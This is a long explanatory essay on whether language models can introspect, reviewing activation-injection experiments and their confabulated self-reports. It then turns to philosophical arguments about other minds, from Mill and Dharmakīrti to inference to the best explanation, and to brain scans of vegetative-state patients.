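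In one experiment, the model read a sentence and had to answer with the first word that came to mind. Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually said, correctly, that it was an accident. But when he also planted the pattern for "bread" in its processing of the earlier sentence, it more often said that it had meant the word and made up a reason for having thought of it.

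Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. He compared planting the matching concept with planting an unrelated one or nothing, to check that interference alone didn't produce the effect. Planting the concept after the inserted word, while the model was reading the question about it, did not have a similar effect. The model's judgment of whether a word was its own therefore seems to depend partly on its activity before the word appeared.

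The experiment resembles "I Spy", in which hearing the name of a toy shortly before the cursor stopped made students more inclined to say they had intended the stop. Here, Lindsey changed the internal state directly, so we know that the answer depended on it. But the answer was wrong about control, because he had chosen the word. A report can therefore depend on a system's internal state and still be wrong about what the system did.

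It is less clear that the planted pattern works as an *intention*. It may just make the earlier sentence seem to have been about bread, so that "bread" looks like a natural reply. Lindsey accepts that the model could be doing anything from recalculating what it would have said to looking up what it had planned to say. All three of his conditions used inserted words. To judge how strong the model's "I meant to" is as evidence, we would need to know how often it accepts words it did choose.

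### Four criteria and a planted thought

Lindsey sets four criteria for a report to demonstrate introspective awareness. The report must be accurate. It must also be grounded, which rules out a model that correctly calls itself a language model only because it was trained to. The connection between state and report must be internal, so a model that infers from its own strange replies that someone has tampered with it doesn't qualify. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, not just put the state into words. If we stimulated a model to say "love" and asked what it was thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because that was the most likely next word, without representing anything about itself.

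To test for this last kind of representation indirectly, Lindsey told the model that researchers could plant thoughts in it and asked whether it detected one. To answer yes, the model has to do more than say the planted word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most successful models, detected and correctly named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials when he planted it at the most effective strength and stage of processing. They often said they noticed something before they had written anything that could have revealed the concept. When he planted nothing, Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. Planting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions.

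With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, so by the rule in odds form a correct detection multiplies the odds of a planted concept by at least 6 or 7. A failure to detect one multiplies them by only about 0.8, so the model's denial is weak evidence. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the colourful details the models added, such as that the thought felt unnaturally intense, may be confabulated. He did not demonstrate the representation directly, and his models date from 2025, so 20 per cent is not an estimate for current ones.

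### Whether an outsider would do as well

Lindsey's criteria do not mention outside observers, who were central for Nisbett and Wilson. Comşa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), also leave them out. Under their "lightweight" definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and the state helps to cause the description. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges from the sentence whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, is high or low.

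Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* with an example about body temperature. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If the man reads it and says he has a fever, his fever has helped to cause an accurate report, but he hasn't introspected. Song and colleagues say that introspection requires privileged access, meaning that the model must learn about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

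The researchers tested four models at temperatures from 0 to 2. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when asked for a "factual" one, they nearly always reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting. When the researchers kept only the clearly high and clearly low settings, the models did no better than chance, or than other models, at judging which setting had produced their own sentences. They were evidently relying on what high-temperature text tends to look like. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) had already reported a failure of introspection across 21 openly available models.

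An earlier test gave a more favourable result. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained a second model on examples of a first model's behaviour, then compared how well each could predict what the first model would do. The first model was more accurate, which suggests that it had information about itself that wasn't in the examples. However, the researchers had trained the models for the task, and they acknowledged that a model might succeed by working through what it would do in the imagined situation. Similarly, a person can predict that she would order soup by imagining the menu, without inspecting anything we would call a state of her mind.

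*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that privileged access matters because, without it, a model's report might come from general inference on evidence that anyone could use. This is a good reason not to call the report introspection, but not a reason to ignore it. If Ruth can tell which bends she steered only by watching a replay, her report still has a likelihood ratio of 3, though we could get the same information from anyone else who watched the replay.

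### Noticing that something is odd

Lindsey's planted-concept test is harder to dismiss than the temperature test because the text alone would give an outsider no evidence of the planted concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated it on two large open models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Depending on where they planted the concept, Qwen reported detecting something on 4 to 54 per cent of coherent trials and Llama on 4 to 32 per cent, but neither named the right concept on more than 14 per cent.

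Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 per cent of these answers were "apple". Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones often came much later. When Lederman and Mahowald ended the planting before the model began its reply, it detected the interference about as often but named the concept much less often. They conclude that the models can detect *that* something unusual has happened but not *what*. On their account, when a model names the right concept, it is mostly because the continued planting eventually pushes it towards producing the word.

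Even the detections probably reflect, in part, a general readiness to say yes. With one setting of strength and position, Qwen also said on 29 per cent of trials that it detected a feeling of having hands. On 16 per cent, it said yes to an absurd question about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for planted thoughts, so a readiness to say yes doesn't explain the whole result.

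Lederman and Mahowald did not repeat the experiment with inserted words, and their account doesn't easily explain its result. If the model detected only that something was odd, planting "bread" should have had no more effect than planting an unrelated word. Lindsey also found that planting worked best slightly over halfway through the model's processing in that experiment, but about two-thirds of the way through in the detection test. He takes this as a sign that the two abilities depend on different mechanisms.

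In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel questioned whether even the detection concerns the model's own states. They added a condition that left the activations alone but stated in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. When the models could only answer that someone had planted a thought or that nothing had happened, Llama and Gemma often called the odd prompt a planted thought. When the models could also answer that the text was the cause, Llama performed near chance and Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may have noticed that something was wrong, but neither could reliably tell a strange prompt from interference with its activations.

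Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so their result doesn't show that those models would fail. They also object more broadly that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model uses its activations for everything it does, including tasks nobody calls introspection, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. They want evidence of a separate process directed at the model's own processing, which the model's answers alone can't provide.

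Singh and colleagues describe work by Macar and colleagues, who found a circuit for detecting anomalies in Gemma. Adding a single learned pattern increased the model's reports of detection by about 75 per cent while leaving the underlying computation largely intact. Training after the initial learning from text had apparently affected how readily the model said yes. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald found that on trials where their models said no, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than normal midway through processing, and then fell. A model's denial can therefore fail to reflect what it detected internally.

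Researchers can also train models to detect planted concepts. Singh and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa in which a trained version of Qwen detected 95.5 per cent of them without false alarms. Singh and colleagues caution that training may create a mechanism specific to the task instead of improving a general ability. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) offers some evidence against this. It reports that the parts of a model that detect planted signals also help it report signals that arise in its normal processing. The overlap was only moderate, though, and the experiments did not settle whether models have privileged access before such training.

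### Whose state is it?

Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, argues that experiments of this kind could succeed completely and still not demonstrate introspection, because introspection requires a subject who has the states being reported. A conversation with a language model is a series of separate computations, which may run on different machines. The main connection between them is the text of the conversation, which the system rereads at each turn. In her view, computations linked in this way are no more a persisting subject than a fictional character's diary is a person.

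She expects the reply that a subject might exist just long enough to introspect, and offers a second argument in case that reply is right. A person who feels hungry can be wrong about whether the feeling is hunger, but can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model that judges its temperature from a paragraph lacks this immunity, because it could make the same judgement about a paragraph from another model.

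This argument is convincing about temperature but less so about planted concepts, because the model doesn't infer those from text that anyone could have written. In the experiment with inserted words, the pattern for "bread" was active in the model that reported it, but the model was wrong about who had produced the word. People make the same kind of mistake about their actions.

Zakharova also fairly objects that the lightweight definition would count any system that monitors and regulates itself as introspecting. But none of her arguments shows that a language model lacks control. Even if there is no persisting subject to introspect, a system's output may still depend on its goals.

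### Changing the goal inside a model

A language model's output depends on its instructions. For example, it will argue for or against a new bypass, depending on which it is told to do. By the test of changing the goal, it controls what it writes, if following an instruction counts as having a goal. A sceptic will object that the goal belongs to the person who wrote the instruction. To find out whether anything inside the model functions as a goal, researchers have to change its internal state while keeping the instruction the same.

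In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues did this for something like beliefs. They gave Llama and Gemma questions along with misleading claims, such as that an encyclopedia lists New York as the capital of France. As the model reasoned towards an answer, they measured how often they could decode "Paris" or "New York" from its activations. The model tended to give the answer they had decoded more often. When they amplified one of the two answers in the activations, the model gave that answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task.

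This experiment gives better evidence about what drives the answer than any self-report the model could produce. But strengthening the pattern for "New York" may only make the model more likely to write "New York", just as stimulating it to say "love" would make it more likely to write "love". And the experiment changed a belief about geography, while control depends on goals.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also claimed that the models could monitor these beliefs, because they learned from examples to predict how dominant each one was. Singh and colleagues disputed this by training a simple classifier on only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", and not the model's reasoning. The classifier predicted the dominance of the true answer in Llama correctly 50 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the model itself and 42 per cent for always guessing the most common category.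 So the evidence that internal states drive the answers is stronger than the evidence that the model can report those states.

Lindsey came closer to changing a goal when he asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The internal pattern for aquariums was stronger than when he told them not to think about the word, though even then it was slightly above its normal level. The models' internal activity therefore depended on his instructions, and he could confirm this without asking them whether they had complied.

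In a fuller experiment, researchers would change one of the model's internal goals, check whether its action followed the new goal, and only then ask what it had been trying to do. If the model acted on the new goal but named the old one, it would have controlled the action and confabulated the reason. If it acted on the old goal but named the new one, its report would be based on a state that had not influenced its action.

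## Arguing from one's own case to other minds

Changing a system's goal and watching what it does can show that the system is in control, but the result would be the same if the system had no experiences. This is true of a neighbour as well as a language model. A woman who sees her neighbour wince can't feel his toothache, and if she somehow did feel it, the pain would be hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes A. J. Ayer, who for this reason called telepathy "no better than the telephone". If she knows that her neighbour has a mind, it seems she must have inferred this from what she can observe, and the only mind she can observe directly is her own.

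### Mill's argument

In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid argued that philosophers who start from the contents of their own minds, as Descartes did, will end up as solipsists. Reid thought belief in other minds needed no proof. A child, he pointed out, doesn't deal with her nurse as if the nurse's thoughts were a conjecture. John Stuart Mill wanted to keep Descartes's starting point and avoid the solipsism. In 1865 he asked how he knew that "the walking and speaking figures which I see and hear" had minds, and he answered with what philosophers call the argument from analogy:

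1. I know from my own case that my feelings depend on my having a body.
2. I also know from my own case that feelings cause certain acts and outward signs. When I burn my hand it hurts, and the pain makes me cry out.
3. Other people have bodies like mine.
4. They act as I do in similar circumstances. When they burn their hands, they cry out.
5. So they probably have feelings like mine.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* describes arguing from one's own case as filling in the middle of a sequence. A woman who can't solve a puzzle is aware of the puzzle, then of her frustration, then of throwing down her pencil. When her brother tries it, she sees only the puzzle and him throwing down the pencil, and she infers that he felt frustrated in between.

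The second step is less secure than Mill supposed. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers didn't know what had led them to choose the stockings on the right, and Wegner thought people merely infer that their thoughts cause their actions. But Mill's argument could work even if feelings didn't cause behavior. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, although it doesn't cause one. If something in the brain causes both the pain and the cry, and the two regularly go together, a cry is still a sign of pain.

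### Acts that one did not will

About twelve hundred years before Mill, the Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti wrote a whole treatise on other minds. He was an idealist, who held that the objects we perceive are nothing over and above our awareness of them. His critics could reply that other people must then exist only in *his* awareness. His argument starts from agency. Henkel (2012), in *How to Avoid Solipsism While Remaining an Idealist*, sets it out roughly like this:

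1. I observe purposive acts, such as speech and deliberate movement.
2. Purposive acts come from a mind that wills them.
3. Some of the acts I observe do not come from my mind.
4. So they come from another mind.

Dharmakīrti supports the second step with his own case, since he speaks when he intends to and stays silent when he doesn't. He relies on introspection for the third, since he thinks that if he had willed the act himself, he would have been aware of it.

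People are not always aware of causing their own actions. In facilitated communication, some facilitators reasoned as Dharmakīrti recommends and wrongly concluded that someone else had written messages they had produced themselves. Such mistakes are rare in waking life but routine in dreams. The dreamer meets people who speak and act without her willing it, and on waking she concludes that her own mind produced them.

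Dharmakīrti devotes most of his treatise to dreams. His main answer is that an inference is valid if acting on it succeeds. A dreamer who treats the figures in her dream as people can hold a conversation with them, so her inference is valid within the dream. She would go wrong only if she tried to continue the conversation after waking up. This gives everyone a good reason to treat other people as if they had minds, but a solipsist could agree, since he also gets better results by treating them that way. Henkel finds a second answer in an obscure verse, which may mean that people dream of others only because they have met others while awake. He supports this with evidence that people who are blind from birth don't see in their dreams. But this answer assumes that the dreamer has met other people, which a solipsist doubts.

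Henkel also asks about a bird that imitates speech. Its words sound purposeful, yet we don't credit the bird with the thoughts they express. One reason is that attempts to talk with it soon fail. Another is that the words come from the mind of the person it copied. Dharmakīrti had already noticed that a will and its effects can be in different places. A man's will causes the flight of a stone he throws and the fall of someone he pushes down the stairs.

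R. K. Sharma objects that this admission destroys the analogy. If somebody else's will can move my body, my movements don't always go with my own will, and I have no fixed connection to extend to others. Henkel replies that Dharmakīrti was arguing by remainder, not by analogy. Purposive acts in general come from a mind, and these don't come from mine, so another mind must account for them. Henkel's reading fits the steps above, but the argument still depends on one's own case. Unless we already accept, as Dharmakīrti did, that everything comes from mind, our evidence for the second step is that our own purposive acts come from our own minds.

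### Ratnakīrti's reply

Ratnakīrti, an eleventh-century scholar at the monastery of Vikramaśīla, belonged to the same idealist tradition and thought that it led to solipsism. As Mahanta explains in *Can a Vijñānavādi Consistently Admit the Existence of Other Mind?*, Ratnakīrti begins his reply by asking what sort of will is supposed to cause another person's act. If it is something the observer could perceive, she has no need to infer it, and since she doesn't perceive it, she should conclude that it isn't there. If it is just will in general, whether or not she could perceive it, she has to know that will in general causes acts, and she has only ever found her own will doing so.

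Ratnakīrti compares this with fire. People learn in the kitchen that fire causes smoke. They also speak of the "fire of digestion" in the stomach, but they can't apply what they learned in the kitchen to it, because the two fires have little in common except the word.

A follower of Dharmakīrti might say that every will is perceptible to at least the person who has it. Ratnakīrti answers that this doesn't help the person making the inference, just as goblins would remain invisible to everyone else even if yogis could see them, as many people of his time believed.

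Ratnakīrti's other main argument uses Dharmakīrti's own idealism against him. Dharmakīrti had argued that blue is the same thing as the awareness of blue, because nobody finds one without the other. Ratnakīrti applies the same reasoning to other people's minds. I never come across your anger apart from my awareness of it, so by Dharmakīrti's reasoning your anger is a state of mine. This is a strong objection to Dharmakīrti, but it has no force for anyone who believes that a blue pot can exist unseen. The argument about will in general is more troubling, because it doesn't depend on idealism.

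Ratnakīrti's solipsism is unusual because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ratnakīrti*, he held that there is only one awareness but did not think it belonged to one person. He considered the distinction between oneself and others part of the same error as the belief in objects outside the mind. Ordinary people can go on believing in each other, just as they do in tables. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Ratnakīrti* draws this comparison to explain a passage where he says that his proof concerns how things really are.

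### Learning what pain is from one's own pain

In *Buddhist idealism and the problem of other minds*, Perrett (2017) concludes that Dharmakīrti and Ratnakīrti were dealing with different problems. Dharmakīrti asked how anyone could know that other minds exist, while Ratnakīrti asked how anyone could form the idea of another mind. Norman Malcolm raised the second problem against Mill's argument in 1958, drawing on Wittgenstein's case against a private language. Mill assumes that I know from my own case what it is to think and feel, an assumption Malcolm called the "fundamental error".

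Suppose a girl learned what "pain" means only from her own pains. It is unclear what she could then mean by saying that there is a pain she doesn't feel. She might say that the other person has the same thing she has when she is in pain. Wittgenstein compared this to explaining "5 o'clock on the sun" by saying that the sun then has the same time as we do at 5 o'clock. Both explanations use familiar words without specifying how they apply to the new case.

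The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if behaviour and bodies played no part in what "pain" means, imagining a table in pain should be as easy as imagining a person in pain. Yet people cannot make sense of a table in pain unless a cartoonist draws it with a face. This suggests that human expression is part of the concept of pain. If so, nobody acquires the concept by looking inward alone.

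Malcolm and P. F. Strawson also objected that calling a pain "mine" already contrasts it with other people's. The encyclopedia rejects this objection, although it agrees with Malcolm on the rest. Someone who has stubbed his toe doesn't first identify a pain and then work out whose it is. When he says "I'm in pain", he isn't picking himself out from a group, any more than he would be if he groaned.

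A defender of Mill can concede to Malcolm that children probably learn the word "pain" from adults who see them fall over and say "That must hurt." But a woman who learned the word that way can still wonder whether those adults ever felt anything, and she can offer the argument from analogy as her reason for thinking they did. How she acquired the concept is a separate question from what justifies her in applying it. She can also think of pains she isn't feeling, such as last year's toothache, so her concept already covers more than her present experience. Malcolm would answer that if behaviour is part of the meaning of "pain", she doesn't need to infer pain from behaviour. That depends on how closely pain and behaviour are connected, and actors who writhe without being in pain and patients who hide their pain suggest that the connection is fairly loose.

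### A conclusion that nobody can check

A doctor who infers from a cough that there is fluid on a patient's lungs can check by ordering an X-ray. No instrument, however advanced, could check the conclusion that the patient has a mind. Ayer contrasted this problem with knowledge of the past, since I could have been born in time to see a battle, but I could not have been someone else. Gilbert Ryle and others took the impossibility of checking to be a decisive objection to arguing by analogy.

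An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* gives several replies to the objection that the argument's conclusion can't be checked directly, even in principle. Scientists accept many hypotheses that they can't in practice check directly, and it isn't obvious why an impossibility in principle should make the evidence any weaker. The chance of getting more evidence also doesn't change the strength of the evidence one has. An old letter naming the builder of a house is equally good evidence whether the deeds are in a bank vault or at the bottom of the sea. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson added in 1972 that if we could verify the conclusion directly, we could also refute it directly, so the possibility of checking counts no more in favour of an argument than against it.

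These replies show that we can have good evidence for something we can't check. But in the driving game, we could calculate how reliable Ruth's reports were only because we knew which bends she had steered. Nobody has a list of which bodies have minds, so if the inference from behaviour is reliable, we have to learn this by argument rather than by counting how often it has been right.

### Generalising from one case

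A traveller shouldn't conclude that everyone in a country plays the violin just because the first person she meets there does. Mill seems to make a similar inference, since he draws a conclusion about all minds after examining only his own.

Ayer replied that he had more than one case, because he had observed thousands of occasions on which his own behaviour went with a mental state. Hyslop and Jackson explain why this doesn't help. Someone who has drawn a thousand marbles from a bag, all of them red, can be confident about the next marble from that bag, but if there are a hundred other bags in the room, she has still looked into only one. Ayer's observations support the conclusion that a great deal of human behaviour goes with mental states, which could be true even if all of that behaviour were his own. Mill needs the conclusion that every body which behaves much as his does has a mind.

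Hyslop and Jackson accept that there is only one case and argue that one can be enough. We need more cases only when a single case can't establish that one thing causes another. A chemist who finds that a new compound melts at 80 degrees doesn't need to test a thousand samples before she expects the next one to melt at 80 degrees too.

In 1972 Hyslop and Jackson held, as Mill had, that the important causal link runs from mental states to behaviour. In 1995 Hyslop argued that this was the wrong link, because inferring a mind from another person's behaviour assumes that like effects have like causes, and often they don't. A room may be warm because of a fire or because of the sun, and a lift can play a recording of "doors closing" without meaning anything by it. It is safer to assume that like causes have like effects. If states of my brain cause my mental states, and other people's brains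 are in similar states, those people should have similar mental states.

In this version, evidence from behaviour matters less than evidence that other people are made as we are. Hyslop thinks the argument is stronger for relying on one's own case, because no one could learn in any other way that a brain state produces a feeling. But the argument also relies on other people's brains being similar to one's own, and no two brains are exactly alike. To know whether a difference matters, we need to know which features of a brain produce a mind.

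### What one case is worth

We can quantify the traveller's problem with Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if *s* out of *n* cases have been positive, the probability that the next will be positive is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A woman who has examined only her own body and found a mind in it has *s* = 1 and *n* = 1. The probability that the next body has a mind is then 2/3, which is lower than most people would accept for their own spouse.

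The rule depends on a prior, an assumption about what was likely before she looked. Laplace assumes that every proportion of bodies with minds, from none to all, was equally likely. A more general formula lets her choose. With a prior called Beta(*a*, *b*), the probability that the next case is positive is

(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Here *a* and *b* act like counts of positive and negative cases already seen. Laplace's rule sets both to 1. If she sets both to 0.01, the answer after one case is 1.01/1.02, or about 99 per cent. Beta(0.01, 0.01) puts more than 95 per cent of its probability on proportions below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent. So she expects members of a kind to be alike, as the chemist does with samples of a compound, and she needs the one case only to learn whether nearly all of them have the property or nearly all lack it.

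| | Laplace's prior, Beta(1, 1) | Members alike, Beta(0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a given body has a mind, before any case | 50% | 50% |
| Probability that the next person has one, after one case | 67% | 99% |
| Probability that the next ten people all have one, after one case | 17% | 97% |

The last row matters because Mill wanted a conclusion about everyone. Both columns start at 50 per cent and use the same single observation, so the whole difference comes from the prior. Whether one case is enough depends on whether having a mind is like having a pulse, which human bodies share, or like playing the violin, which varies from person to person. A woman can collect evidence about this, because when she finds a basic function in her own body, such as breathing or digestion, she tends to find it in other people's as well. But she can't check other people for minds in the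 same way, so she has to judge whether having a mind belongs with those functions.

The calculation is also flawed because her own body was not picked at random. Only a being with a mind could examine itself for one, so whoever does so is certain to find one. Given a hundred human bodies, one hypothesis might be that all of them have minds, and another that exactly one does. If somebody could pick a body at random and look inside, finding a mind would be 100 times as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second. But a mind that examines itself will find a mind on either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for Clare, who said "I steered" equally often whether or not she had.

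The woman might object that she could have been any of the hundred bodies, and that she would have been very lucky to be the only one with a mind. But it is hard to say what it would mean for *her* to have been a body without a mind.

Her finding does rule out the hypothesis that nobody has a mind. If she was already convinced that human bodies either all have minds or all lack them, she can conclude that they all have them, regardless of how she came by her example. But if she took seriously the possibility that only one human body has a mind, her own case gives her no evidence against it. Her conclusion therefore depends even more on her prior than the table suggests.

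Hyslop's causal argument is less vulnerable to this difficulty. Anyone with a mind will find one when she looks, but having a mind doesn't guarantee that wine will dull it, that a blow to the head will interrupt it, or that an injection in the gum will stop a toothache. Because those results could have been different, they are evidence that her mind depends on ordinary processes in her body, which other people's bodies also contain. A solipsist can still suppose that her mind also depends on some further feature that nobody else has. If she has had that feature all her life, she can't remove it to see what happens, so experimenting on herself can't rule it out, but it gives her no reason to believe in the feature either.

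## Other minds as the best explanation of behaviour

A woman comes home to find a window broken, the drawers open and her silver gone. She has never seen a burglary, but she concludes that she has been burgled because that is the best explanation she can think of for all three facts. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Unlike generalisation from past cases, which leads only to further cases of the same kind, it can lead to things that nobody could observe. Physicists believe in electrons on this basis. In 1984 the philosopher Robert Pargetter argued that we can justify our belief in other minds in the same way. This would avoid generalising from a single case, which the argument from analogy seems to do.

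### Minds and electrons

*The Hypothesis of Other Minds* (Stemmer, 1987) discusses Pargetter's argument using the example of a man with a deep cut in his hand. The man clutches the hand, turns pale, groans and says that it hurts. For Pargetter, the best explanation is that the man is in pain, and that his pain is much like ours in similar circumstances. An observer can reach this conclusion by asking what would make someone behave like that, without comparing the man with herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the method has the further advantage that it can support belief in the minds of animals and people who behave quite differently from the observer.

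An explanation is the best only in comparison with its rivals. Pargetter considers three and finds them all implausible.

One rival explanation is that God works other people like puppets. This doesn't by itself lead us to expect an injured man to groan, since a puppeteer could just as easily make him whistle. To predict the groan, we have to add that God makes every body behave exactly as it would if it had a mind. The hypothesis then fits all the evidence, but only by copying the explanation it was supposed to replace and adding a puppeteer. It also wouldn't help a solipsist, because God would be another mind.

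Another rival hypothesis is that I alone have mental states that cause my behaviour. Something other than pain must then make other people groan, and happen to produce the same words and gestures that pain produces in me. This requires two explanations where one would do. It also doesn't explain why I would be the exception, when I was born and brought up like everybody else.

The remaining rival explanation is that other people's mental states are entirely different in nature from mine. Perhaps the cut gives the man the experience I have when I smell coffee, and this experience makes him clutch his hand and groan. If it has the same causes and effects in him that pain has in me, he will behave just as I would. We can object that the hypothesis supposes a difference between people for no reason, but nothing in his behaviour counts against it.

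Andrew Melnyk made a related objection to Pargetter in 1994. Physicists know an electron by what it does, such as how it moves in a magnetic field, and don't need to know anything else about it. The man's behaviour similarly shows that something in him results from injuries and leads to groaning, but not that it *hurts*. The observer knows about hurting because she has been hurt herself. Melnyk concluded that behaviour supports belief in other minds only with help from one's own case.

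Pargetter could reply that the observer's own case merely gives her the idea. A detective might dream that a burglar came in through the skylight and then confirm it with fingerprints, and the dream wouldn't be part of the evidence. But Melnyk thinks that the observer's own case is part of the evidence, more like the detective's knowledge that a burglar used the skylight next door. From her own pains, the observer knows that at least one human body has states that hurt and lead to groaning. If she didn't know this, other people's groans would be evidence only of some unknown cause of groaning.

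Melnyk suggested that a complete answer to the problem may have to combine several approaches. He is probably right, but an argument that draws on one's own case also has some of the difficulties of generalising from it.

Functionalists, who define each mental state by its typical causes and effects, seem to have an easier solution. If pain is just the inner state that injuries cause and that causes groaning, there is no further question of whether the man's state hurts. Alec Hyslop objects, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on other minds, that functionalism is a theory about all minds, so nobody can know it is true without already knowing that other people have minds. And a functionalist can directly check the theory against what pain is like only in her own case.

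### If consciousness causes nothing

Stemmer accepts that we should treat other minds as a scientific hypothesis, but thinks there is a better one. Suppose a man cuts his leg, groans and clutches it, and later eats a biscuit with obvious pleasure. The hypothesis of other minds requires a different mental state to explain each behaviour. But we also know that cutting certain nerve pathways can reduce a person's groaning, so a full explanation has to include states of the nervous system. Once it does, Stemmer argues, we can leave out the mental states. The injury produces a brain state, which produces the groan. This explanation predicts the same behaviour and assumes fewer hidden things.

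Stemmer's brain-state explanation is a more serious rival than a divine puppeteer, because we have independent evidence that such brain states exist and cause behaviour. But it is a rival only if the pain is something over and above the brain state. If the pain is the brain state, Stemmer has only described it in other terms, just as saying that fast-moving molecules burned a cook's finger doesn't show that the stove wasn't hot. We would still need a reason to think that this brain state hurts, and the groan doesn't provide one, because the brain state would explain the groan whether or not it hurt.

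The difficulty is greatest for epiphenomenalists, who hold that the brain produces conscious experiences but that these experiences have no effects. Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine sounds but which doesn't help drive it. If he was right, the man's pain doesn't explain his groan or even his saying "I am in pain". Pargetter's argument would then fail, because it depends on mental states explaining what people do. The argument from analogy could still work, because a groan can be a sign of pain without being caused by it.

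In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers argued that physical causes are enough to explain behaviour, but he also called inference to the best explanation "as good a solution" to the problem of other minds as we are likely to get. The two claims are compatible if the inference explains a person's own experiences rather than behaviour. The simplest laws that would explain a woman's experiences connect kinds of brain state with kinds of experience. These laws aren't specific to her, so they also apply to her neighbour.

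This argument is reasonable, but it starts from the woman's own experiences and is close to Hyslop's version of the argument from analogy. An epiphenomenalist can therefore still infer that other people have minds, but she can't claim, as Pargetter did, that the inference doesn't rely on her own case.

### Imagining tennis

If experiences do have effects, some behaviour should be hard to explain without them. A striking example comes from patients in a vegetative state, who have periods of wakefulness with their eyes open but show no sign of being aware of themselves or their surroundings. In 2006, Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who had been in this state for five months after a car accident. On some trials, she heard a recorded instruction to imagine playing tennis, and thirty seconds later one to relax. On others, she was told to imagine visiting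 the rooms of her home (Shea and Bayne 2010, *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness*).

After the tennis instruction, her supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, became active. After the instruction about her home, the active areas were ones that people use to find their way around. The researchers could not distinguish either pattern statistically from that of healthy volunteers doing the same tasks. They concluded that she had decided to cooperate, and that this confirmed "beyond any doubt" that she was conscious.

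Critics proposed that the words "tennis" and "house" had triggered the activity automatically. In *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) answered that this explanation fits the facts less well. Automatic responses to words usually last a few seconds and occur in areas that process words. The patient's activity lasted the full thirty seconds, until the recording told her to rest, and occurred in areas involved in the imagined activities. The researchers also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity in those areas.

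This time they called her awareness the "most parsimonious explanation", a more defensible claim. One healthy volunteer is a weak control, since an injured brain might sustain an automatic response for longer. Shea and Bayne acknowledge this possibility but point out that vegetative patients' responses to other sounds have roughly normal timing.

The scans are good evidence that the woman had some control over what she imagined, because her brain activity changed to match the different goals the experimenters gave her. Klein (2017), in *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State*, doubts that this amounts to intentional agency. He compares such patients to people with severe akinetic mutism, who can't form and maintain intentions to act. According to *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, a discussion of Klein's paper, people with akinetic mutism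 can still follow instructions and answer questions. Klein thinks the patients who respond in the scanner are probably conscious, but he doesn't think the scans show that they form intentions of their own.

Klein's comparison would explain why a woman who could cooperate with an experiment never tried to get out of bed. Shea and Bayne suggest other explanations, such as damage to the pathways that carry commands to the muscles. But even if Klein is right, he has mainly shown that the patient may be unable to start anything by herself. A man who leaves his chair only when asked, but then walks to the door or the window as requested, still controls where he walks.

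Whether the woman was conscious is a separate question. Shea and Bayne point out that she didn't report her experiences or her surroundings, so the case for consciousness has to rest on the evidence that she acted voluntarily. The philosopher Neil Levy urged caution about this inference, because people do many things without being conscious of doing them. In one experiment he cites, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, although later researchers had trouble reproducing the result. Shea and Bayne reply that unconscious influences mostly affect routine actions, and imagining a walk through your home on command isn't routine for most people. They add that even a driver who steers without thinking is usually conscious of the road. They conclude that the scans are fairly strong but not decisive evidence of consciousness.

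They also say they would be convinced by a patient who used imagery to answer questions about her life. Martin Monti and his colleagues reported something like this in 2010. They asked a patient to imagine tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other. He answered five of six yes-or-no questions correctly and gave no readable response to the sixth. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

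### How many patients respond

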